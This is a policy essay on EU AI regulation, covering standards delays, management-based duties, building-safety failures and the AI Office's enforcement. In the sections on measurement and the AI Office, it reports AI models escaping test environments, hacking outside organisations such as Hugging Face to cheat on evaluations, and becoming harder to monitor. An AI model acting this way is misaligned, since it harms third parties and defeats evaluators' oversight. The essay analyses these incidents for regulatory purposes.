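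Suppose the team gets into 40% of organisations in both groups at first, and two years later gets into 28% in the sectors with uniform rules and 35% in the others. The success rate has fallen by 12 percentage points with uniform rules and by 5 without them, so uniform rules would account for about 7 points, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently. If security got worse in countries that had to give up strict rules of their own, national discretion had been protecting people there.

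The European Commission would probably start with cross-border sectors, which may already be better defended, so the two groups would not be perfectly comparable. Switching the sectors over in random order would solve that, though few governments would agree to it. Comparable figures on real attacks would also help, and the Commission proposes that organisations in all member states answer the same questions about ransomware.

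Nobody can run this test on frontier developers, because all 27 member states use the same models and share the same EU duties. Researchers could test the value of discretion in emergency response more directly by giving every government the same simulated attack, in which criminals use an AI model to shut down hospital computers, and recording how long each takes to warn its neighbours and restore care. If countries with very different arrangements did equally well, that would support letting each country choose its own. If one arrangement were clearly faster wherever governments had tried it, the EU would have good reason to require it everywhere.

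## Can technical standards arrive in time and settle what is safe?

Uniform technical requirements are of little use unless they are written while they still fit the technology. The AI Act's harmonised standards are the best available test of whether that can happen. All of them concern high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models, so they offer frontier developers and their supervisors only indirect evidence.

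### Forty-one months to the first citation

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023 and left the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the deadline as 30 April 2025, which the committee missed by a wide margin.

In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency steps, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would still go out for public comment, in a stage called the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

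EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date it takes legal effect, after citation in the Official Journal.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | CEN and CENELEC accept the request |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 30 April 2025 | The deadline for the standards passes |
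| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the emergency measures |
| January 2026 | The enquiry on the quality management draft ends |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote on that draft closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt it as EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect |

About 41 months passed between the request in May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026. At the time of the request, GPT-4 was two months old and Google had not yet released Gemini. By November 2026, Anthropic had released four new generations (Claude 2 to Claude 5), Google four (Gemini 1 to Gemini 4) and OpenAI two (GPT-5 and GPT-6). These counts are rough, because companies choose their own version numbers. But at Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 450 in those 41 months.

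The comparison is a little unfair to the committee because the Commission made its request more than a year before the AI Act became law and had to amend it in 2025 to match the final text. Even counting from the Act's entry into force, though, the first citation took just over 26 months, longer than the 24 months legislators had allowed before most high-risk duties began.

Cybersecurity standards have moved faster. In April 2025, the standards bodies accepted a request to support the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 19 months, compared with 38 months from request to publication for AI. European standardisation therefore does not fully explain the slowness. Engineers have had decades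 to agree on how to secure a router, much longer than they have had to agree on how to test an AI system for bias.

EN 18286 covers who in a company is responsible for what, which records to keep, and how to control changes to a system. Advice of this kind goes out of date slowly. ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, for example, kept its 2015 edition for a decade. So 41 months may be tolerable for EN 18286, though it would be far too long for a test of how well a model resists attack.

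The standards on faster-moving subjects are further behind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists six other main drafts: risk management; logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness; cybersecurity; data quality; and bias. In early 2026, none had reached the enquiry stage. As far as public records show, none had been cited by early December, less than four weeks before the end of the target quarter.

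EN 18286 gives some idea of how long they may still need, as it took nine months from the end of its enquiry to its legal effect. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so skipping that stage might save up to five months. But an objection that would have changed the text then has to wait for a second edition.

### How late standards postponed the law

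The new standard EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that it "changes everything", but companies had no standard to follow for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover the AI system itself, including its accuracy and human oversight. The Commission had anticipated this gap and in November 2025 proposed to postpone the duties.

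The European Commission wanted the start date of the duties to depend on when harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes itself) or its own guidelines were ready. Once this support was ready, the Commission would issue a decision. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and twelve months later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. If the decision never came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

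The European Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and chose what Cuatrecasas calls "fixed, certain dates". A company that sells recruitment software can budget more easily around a known date than around a future decision in Brussels. The two institutions adopted the Commission's two final deadlines, which delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in products.

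The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) aims to have the necessary standards and support measures in place before the rules apply. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force in late July and postponed the duties on stand-alone systems less than a week before they were due to begin. Careful companies had by then spent two years preparing for the original date.

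Legislators also gave up the chance of an earlier start by choosing the final deadlines. Under the Commission's plan, if it had made its decision at the end of 2026, the duties on stand-alone systems would have applied by the end of June 2027, five months before the date now in the law. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for those systems. Given the state of the drafts, the Commission could have met that date only by relying largely on its own guidelines.

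A transitional rule that Cuatrecasas describes will extend the delay's effects beyond 2028. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A 16-month postponement therefore adds 16 months of new products that can qualify for this exemption. Software changes often, so many of these products will lose the exemption fairly soon, but a company might delay a useful safety improvement to keep it.

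### What each timetable rewards

Fixed dates give industry a better reason to finish the standards than the Commission's mechanism would have. Experts from industry help to write the standards, and some of their employers will have to follow them. Suppose a company expects compliance to cost €200,000 a month. Under the Commission's mechanism, a six-month delay in the standards could have saved it €1.2 million, so its experts would have had a reason to raise further objections. With a fixed date, the same delay saves nothing, and the company has to meet the duties without a standard to rely on.

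The Commission's plan had two protections against stalling. The final deadlines limited how much anyone could gain by stalling, and the Commission could have started the countdown to the law applying by issuing its own guidelines. But this second protection would have tempted the Commission to declare thin guidance sufficient so that the law would apply sooner.

A fixed date works only if people believe it won't move. The EU has already postponed these duties once because the standards were late, and companies may expect it to do so again in 2027. If they do, they will again have an incentive to delay the standards. A fixed date also gives more bargaining power to anyone willing to block a draft, because colleagues who need a text by December may accept a weaker one to finish on time.

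There is no good evidence that anyone has stalled deliberately. The subject was new, the law was changing, and a committee that works by consensus is slow even when everyone wants to finish. The incentive to delay still matters when designing a frontier AI law, because a month's delay could be worth far more than €200,000 to a developer.

### What the standards leave open

Standards that arrive on time can still be of little use. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 raise doubts about the content of the AI standards. None could quote a finished text on accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, because the drafts are confidential until the enquiry. Their criticisms are based mostly on published plans, earlier international standards and the requirements of the AI Act, so the final standards may be better.

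Tamponi and colleagues studied robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing when its inputs change. They compared two programs that look for disease in medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its researchers tested it against deliberately manipulated images. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both programs use the same general type of neural network, but a test designed for one would miss the main danger to the other.

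The standards planned in 2025 made few such distinctions. According to Tamponi and colleagues, they treated robustness as a uniform block and dealt almost exclusively with neural networks in general, leaving general-purpose models "largely uncovered", though the Commission had requested verifiable specifications and, where relevant, requirements for particular uses. The Joint Research Centre, by contrast, wanted a few requirements that apply across sectors but are prescriptive enough to use. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both that general and that prescriptive. They propose short general standards linked to more detailed ones for each field, with a shared collection of tests that the standards bodies can update between editions.

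AI agents are a second weak point. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching a database, writing code and sending emails, with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues find that the drafts address agents only in part. Neither the AI Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category, but the draft on risk management requires companies to consider how autonomous a system is, and the draft on cybersecurity covers some of the dangers of letting a system use outside tools. However, researchers published the most useful classifications of attacks on agents after the main drafting of the cybersecurity standard, and the working documents did not yet reflect them, so this part of the standard was going out of date before the public had seen it.

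Many agents also fall outside these standards. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, but one that writes and deploys code generally isn't, although it could do a lot of damage.

The third weakness would remain even if the committee worked quickly and fully understood the technology. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding what is appropriate involves choices about which mistakes matter. Its example is an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy.

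Some invented figures show the problem. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma.

- An app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99,800 times, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but it misses every cancer.
- A second app finds 180 of the 200 cancers and wrongly alarms 5% of the healthy people, or 4,990 of them. Its accuracy is only 95%, though most doctors would much rather have it.

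The second app still causes about 28 false alarms for every cancer it finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary biopsy does, how many appointments are available and how much people fear a missed cancer. A standard can require the company to report both missed cancers and false alarms, and to test the app on people with different skin colours. But the committee would have to make a value judgement to decide how many false alarms are too many.

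Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect European standards bodies to avoid setting acceptable error rates for AI. These bodies usually stay away from hard questions of value, and experts have not agreed on what rates are acceptable for most uses. The standards will probably tell companies how to choose and document a threshold, but leave the threshold itself to the company and eventually to the authorities. That would turn what looks like a requirement about results into something close to a management-based duty.

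### Private drafting with public legal effect

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute between an Irish builder and the supplier of crushed stone that had damaged a building. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court could therefore interpret the standard as it would a statute.

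The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org*, followed in March 2024. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. Standards bodies hold copyright in their texts and sell them. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

The rulings made the European Commission more responsible for standards it does not write. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check each finished text before citing it. Seven of its officials, five of them from a unit of the AI Office, follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The check before citation doesn't seem to have been the main cause of delay, at least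 for EN 18286, which took legal effect only three months after its adoption.

But the Commission also described standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It said it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that followed the proper procedure and met the legal requirements. Where the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, almost any threshold could meet it, so the Commission's check is likely to be weakest on questions of acceptable error.

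Its reply stemmed from a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working papers. When the group asked for the affiliations, Commission officials said they held no documents showing them. So outsiders can't easily check how much influence the large companies have, and it isn't clear that the Commission can either.

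The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported. In April 2026 she pointed out that the Court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public may see the minutes, agendas and lists of participants, according to the letter in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

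The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026, case record). She still wants more openness, as the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) indicates. The Commission doesn't have to comply because the Ombudsman cannot give binding orders. Publishing minutes might make experts less frank or slow them down, but publishing a list of participants and their employers would have few drawbacks.

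### The Commission's fallback

If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that doesn't match the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no standard on the subject cited in the Official Journal, and no such citation expected within a reasonable time.

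That last condition makes the power hard to use against a committee that is late but still working. JTC 21 missed its deadline in April 2025, but for most of the time since, it has been able to promise a text within a year. The Commission would also need people to write the standards. A dozen officials can review drafts, but writing seven standards on subjects from bias to cybersecurity is a much bigger job, and many of the specialists they would consult already sit on JTC 21.

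Common specifications do have an advantage over standards. National governments vote on them through a committee of officials, so a threshold they set would have more political authority than one agreed among experts whose employers the public can't identify. Common specifications may therefore be more useful for setting the few numbers that involve a value judgement than for replacing whole standards. Under current law, though, the Commission can't choose to use them that way, because it may adopt them only when the standards process has failed.

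For frontier models the fallback isn't available at all yet, because the Commission has not requested any standards for them.

### Why the EU still wants standards

The main argument for standards is that the knowledge they require is spread across many professions. Designing a good test for a medical AI system takes statisticians, doctors, software engineers and people who know how hospitals buy equipment, and no ministry employs all of them. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 has brought together more kinds of participants than any previous work on AI standards in Europe, including small companies, academics and civil society groups. This is a fairly modest claim, because Europe had done little such work before, and it doesn't show how much influence each group has. But the committee has plainly drawn on more expertise than a handful of officials could supply.

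Standards also help companies that sell in several countries. JTC 21 adopts some international standards and adapts others to the AI Act, so a company in Korea or Canada may be able to reuse much of its testing for Europe. Companies would probably lose some of this benefit if the Commission wrote its own specifications from scratch. But an international committee has no particular reason to protect the fundamental rights in EU law, and adapting its texts takes time.

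Having no standards also burdens companies. Each has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and two national authorities may disagree with its answer and with each other. The European Parliament and Council blamed late standards and late national preparations for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Under the AI Act, a company that makes a biometric identification system can assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, but otherwise it must pay an outside assessor. In late 2025 member states were also late in appointing these assessors, so some companies could have had no lawful way to sell their products.

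These arguments support using standards as a source of methods, but give much less support to a timetable that depends on standards. If legislators had written the high-risk requirements precisely enough to apply without standards, as the Council demanded of such laws in 1985, companies would have lost some certainty when the standards were late, but the public would not have lost 16 months of protection.

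### How much of this applies to frontier models

The most important difference between the two cases is that the Code of Practice was ready before frontier developers' duties began, so those duties did not have to wait for JTC 21. If a standard for frontier models came late, companies would rely on the Code for longer, but the delay would not by itself postpone their duties.

A request for frontier standards could still take years to produce anything. If the Commission made one in January 2027 and the work went at the speed of EN 18286, the first citation would come in June 2030. At the speed of the Cyber Resilience Act standards, the first standard would appear in August 2028. The committee might go faster than JTC 21 did, since it could start from the Code and would cover only a few companies and one broad kind of product. But those companies employ a large share of the people qualified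 to write such a standard, so finding independent experts would be even harder.

The criticism of uniform robustness standards applies more strongly to frontier models. Tamponi and colleagues show that the right test depends on how people use a system, and a frontier model has many uses. The same model may summarise a patient's records and repair a bank's software, so a committee would find it very hard to choose the changes the model must withstand. The committee could instead define tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but those tests go out of date quickly as models improve.

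Rules on procedure, such as what an incident report should contain, would last longer. Experience with EN 18286 suggests that a standards body can write such rules, though slowly, and that they may still be useful when they are finished.

Acceptable risk is harder to settle for frontier models than for the melanoma app, because doctors can count the app's missed cancers and false alarms even if they disagree about the right balance between them. A standards committee that lets the company decide how many false alarms are acceptable is even less likely to set an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

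## Can anyone check that a safety goal has been met?

Legislators could write an acceptable probability of catastrophe into the law instead of leaving it to a standards committee. But the limit would bind developers only if someone could tell when a developer had exceeded it. The fourth prediction was that where nobody can tell, a goal-setting law becomes a management-based duty in practice.

### When to regulate results, means or management

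*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's work they target. Management-based duties apply to its planning, prescriptive rules to its actions, and goal-setting rules to the results. Companies usually know better than governments how to reduce the harm they cause, but they have too little reason to pay for it or to share what they know. The best way for a government to use companies' knowledge depends on two conditions.

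The first condition is how much it costs to measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it. For example, officials can work out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. The second condition is how similar companies are to each other and how stable their technology is. If they all work in much the same way for years, the government can identify a good method once and require everyone to use it.

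| | Similar companies, stable technology | Varied companies or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Goal-setting or prescriptive rules | Goal-setting rules |
| **Results are costly or impossible to measure** | Prescriptive rules | Management-based duties |

American meat inspection shows how a management-based duty can work. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Since 1996, federal rules have required each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan looks good, so inspectors have some check on the result as well as the plan.

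Management-based duties belong in the bottom right of the table because the alternatives work badly there, but these duties may not work well either. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies probably won't carry out expensive plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator can make them take the public's interests seriously.

### What would prove a breach

Frontier developers are fairly similar at any one time, since they train the same general kind of model on similar hardware, but their methods change too quickly for the technology to count as stable. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and computation, the easiest input to count, poorly predicts what a model can do. Most duties to keep frontier AI safe therefore fall in the bottom right of the table.

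A law can prescribe encryption methods because they are well established. An official can check whether a developer reported an incident on time by comparing two dates.

A good way to classify any other duty is to ask what would prove a breach. Suppose the law required developers to keep the risk of catastrophe "acceptably low". To judge whether a developer had complied, the supervisor would have to examine its risk assessment, its tests and its reasons for going ahead. The outcome alone would not settle this, because even a very small risk sometimes leads to disaster, and a developer that goes years without one might have been lucky. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the supervisor can object to how a developer manages risk, either because its criteria are poorly justified or because it ignored them.

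Article 55 of the AI Act is therefore mostly management-based, and rewording it as a goal would not change that. A government that can't measure results has to examine a company's planning closely, which takes many more skilled officials than leaving the planning to the company and checking the results later.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces goal-setting law back to the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law under which a builder could be put to death if a house collapsed and killed its owner. Anyone could see that a house had collapsed, but modern buildings can fail in ways that take years to notice.

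In the early 1990s, New Zealand adopted a building code that set goals, one of which was that outer walls should adequately keep out moisture. Builders began using new types of cladding, narrow eaves or none, and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding in thousands of homes and rotted the frames. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion in financial liability, or about 6% of the country's annual output. They add that earlier reviews blamed the goal-setting law.

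In a 2003 article, the political scientist Peter May blamed the leaks on weak accountability. Local councils, or private certifiers whom builders could hire instead, had to decide whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry for decades. They often had little evidence, and the leaks appeared long after they had signed the certificate. Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback between the local authorities and the people who needed to learn from their experience. It also finds that insurance and liability law failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks, which suggests that lawsuits may not be able to replace official checks.

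The goal of preventing damp walls was vague but reasonable. The main failure was in checking whether buildings met it, though official guidance contributed by allowing untreated timber. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, New Zealand replaced the regime in 2004 with a more conservative one that still set goals. Lawmakers evidently thought they could fix the problem without returning to a fully prescriptive code.

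### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread through the building's combustible exterior cladding and killed 72 people. English law required external walls to adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height and use. The goal was sound, but the public inquiry found that the tower's walls had not met it.

Designers relied on government guidance, Approved Document B, to find out how to meet the goal. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) criticises this guidance as unclear and badly suited to modern cladding. One of the guidance's ratings, Class 0, was based on small-scale tests of how a product's surface burned. These tests did not show how a complete wall would behave. Many people in the construction industry treated the guidance as if it were the law.

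The government had good reason to correct the guidance. In a 2001 test, panels of the type later used on Grenfell Tower burned violently, but officials did not publish the results or tighten the rules. In 2013, after a fire at another London block killed six people, a coroner called for a review of the guidance, but the review was still unfinished when Grenfell burned.

Checking also failed. The Inquiry found that manufacturers manipulated fire tests and misled customers, that certification bodies did not challenge them properly, and that the council's building inspectors did not examine the cladding design carefully enough. But better inspectors would still have relied on defective guidance, so the guidance was the more basic failure.

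The Code of Practice could create a similar problem for frontier AI. If developers and officials come to treat it as everything Article 55 requires, a test that no longer detects a danger could stay in use because everyone can cite the Code to justify it. The Inquiry wanted the English guidance to warn readers that following it would not necessarily satisfy the law. The Code already contains a similar warning, but a warning doesn't help much unless somebody also keeps the tests up to date.

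### What the evidence from dangerous industries shows

In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study for the American pipeline regulator. It classifies rules by whether they require certain means or certain ends, and by whether they target one cause of an accident or the problem as a whole, because its committee thought the usual contrast between prescriptive and performance-based rules was too crude. A rule on pipe thickness requires a specific means, a limit on leaks requires a specific end, and a duty to run a safety management programme requires a means aimed at the whole problem.

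The committee found too little evidence to rank these types. Catastrophes are so rare that accident counts seldom show whether a law has prevented any, and researchers have made few good comparisons. The committee concluded that the right choice depends on the hazard and on what the companies and the regulator can do. The study reports that regulators often can't tell whether their own rules work, but it does not trace any disaster to a bad goal or bad guidance.

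May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, studied building, food and nuclear safety. He found gaps in accountability where governments had moved from prescribing actions to regulating management systems or results. These gaps can weaken the regime and allow subtle forms of regulatory capture. A frontier AI supervisor would face the same danger because it would often have to rely on the developer to explain what a test result means.

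### Why frontier AI safety is hard to measure

Checking a limit on catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes would take far too long. Suppose a law limited the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per model per year. If no catastrophe occurs in n years of use, added up across models, statisticians can be 95% confident that the annual chance per model is below about 3/n. Showing that the limit had been met would therefore take 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, or 150 calendar years with 20 frontier models in use at a time. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but every new model changes it.

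Supervisors therefore have to rely on indirect tests. For example, testers might try 3,000 times to make a model explain how to build a weapon. If they never succeed, they can be 95% confident that such attempts work less than 0.1% of the time. But if the true rate is 0.05%, criminals who make 10,000 attempts can expect about five successes. They may also think of better methods than the testers used. And an explanation is only one step towards a working weapon, so the test can't show how likely an attack is.

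Models can also undermine the tests. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on their evaluation. A score obtained that way does not measure what the test was meant to examine. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

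Even honest results depend on how testers count them. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses the other 50. Its score is 80% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 60% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, because someone may later find a way round the refusals. But other developers could count differently, so a legal limit on the score would mean little unless the law also fixed the method of counting.

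### What the AI Office can check

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had formal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as three steps:

1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the information is not enough or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including source code.
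3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The power to evaluate models matters most for checking results because it lets officials collect their own evidence, much as meat inspectors can take their own samples.

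The AI Office has started more gently. On its information site, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

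The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies and questions about safety to a smaller group of developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some had received none because the AI Office was already in close contact with them. The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

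Nearly all of these questions are about what arrangements the company has, and few are about how well they work. This supports the fourth prediction but isn't conclusive, because a supervisor would sensibly ask for documents first even if it planned to test the models later.

### An observable failure and a dispute over jurisdiction

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several in 2026. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An investigator can observe a break-in, unlike the probability of catastrophe, but the public learned of these cases largely because the companies disclosed them.

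The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews and notes that Virkkunen did not name the companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says the EU is investigating both companies, but a request for information normally comes before a formal investigation.

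Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion protects a company's internal tests. But Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from developing a model, and the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but reached a real company's servers is hard to classify as either internal or real-world. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the AI Office could ask for paperwork about models on the market but might have no power over the pre-market stage, when the clearest failures of 2026 occurred.

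### Too few people to test the models

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ because they cover different groups. Stan's figure of 36 is for the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament, in a reply, that the whole office had more than 140 staff and its AI safety unit had over 40. Just before enforcement began, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

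If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Money is also a problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the UK's institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two AI Office staff had left to join it.

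Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report breaches. An employee can save officials months of work by reporting that a company skipped a test, but can't tell them whether the tests it ran were good enough.

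Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, where they would see decisions as the company made them, including those about internal tests. But a team of four in each of six companies would take 24 people, two-thirds of the 36 that Stan reports, and those 24 would have less time to compare companies.

### Making developers disclose their judgements

Martino Lena argues that access alone won't help if officials can't recognise the judgements behind a safety claim. Counting refusals is one of her three examples. In another, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. In the third, Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it.

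She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, the developer would disclose what it decided and why. The AI Office would not prescribe the answer, but it could compare companies and question any that stood out. For example, if five developers stopped testing after experts had spent 500 hours trying to break a model's safeguards and a sixth stopped after 50, the AI Office could ask the sixth to justify stopping so early.

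The proposal is practical, and the AI Office could begin with documents that are already public. It would also separate technical findings from choices about how much danger to accept, so legislators could see which choices they had left to companies. But disclosure gives the supervisor no standard for rejecting a bad choice. If all six developers stopped after 50 hours, none would stand out. Companies might also learn to write reassuring explanations that reveal little, as many already do in reports to investors. The proposal would improve a management-based duty without turning it into a goal-setting one.

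### Do imperfect checks still help?

Supporters of management-based duties reply that a check can improve behaviour even if it misses a lot. Coglianese and Lazer observe that companies sometimes overlook improvements that would benefit both themselves and the public, because looking for them costs money. A company that has to analyse its risks may find those improvements. Massachusetts, for example, requires users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan.

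Some evidence suggests that this works. The economist Lori Bennear compared American factories in states with and without such planning laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). She found that the laws reduced releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30%, though the effect lasted only about six years. But a separate federal law required factories to report their releases publicly, so managers knew others could see whether they improved. Frontier developers have no comparable figure for catastrophic risk. Coglianese and Nash noted in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that there were still relatively few empirical studies of such duties.

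Fines can also make an unreliable check effective. Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €10 billion, so its maximum fine is €300 million, and a precaution would cost it €20 million. If officials had a 10% chance of noticing that the precaution was missing, the expected fine would be €30 million, and the developer would save money by taking the precaution. If the chance were 5%, the expected fine would be €15 million and the developer would save money by skipping the precaution, so a few more inspectors could change its decision.

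That argument works best when a missing precaution is easy to recognise, such as a test that a developer never ran. Fines do much less against honest mistakes. If the developer and the supervisor both trust a test that misses a danger, a larger fine won't reveal the danger.

A weak check can make things worse by giving people false confidence. The certificates for the products used on Grenfell Tower reassured people who might otherwise have asked harder questions. An AI supervisor could reduce this danger by publishing both what it tested and what it did not. For example, a hospital that wants to use a model could be misled if it learns only that the model passed, and not that nobody tested it for attacks on hospital networks.

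### Measurements that would make a goal enforceable

Nobody can measure the overall probability of catastrophe, but supervisors could measure several things that contribute to it. The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Goal | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with less than €10 million can steal the weights | An independent team with that budget tries to | The team may miss a route that a thief would find |
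| The model gives untrained people little help with biological weapons | A trial compares people with and without the model on harmless substitute tasks | The tasks may differ from the real ones |
| Safeguards withstand determined users | Skilled testers record how many hours they need to get past them | Attackers share successful methods after release |
| The developer notices when a model misbehaves | Evaluators plant acts of sabotage and count how many the monitors catch | A capable model may think of subtler ones |
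| Models under test stay inside the test environment | Outsiders check the logs and count escapes | The logs may not record every escape |

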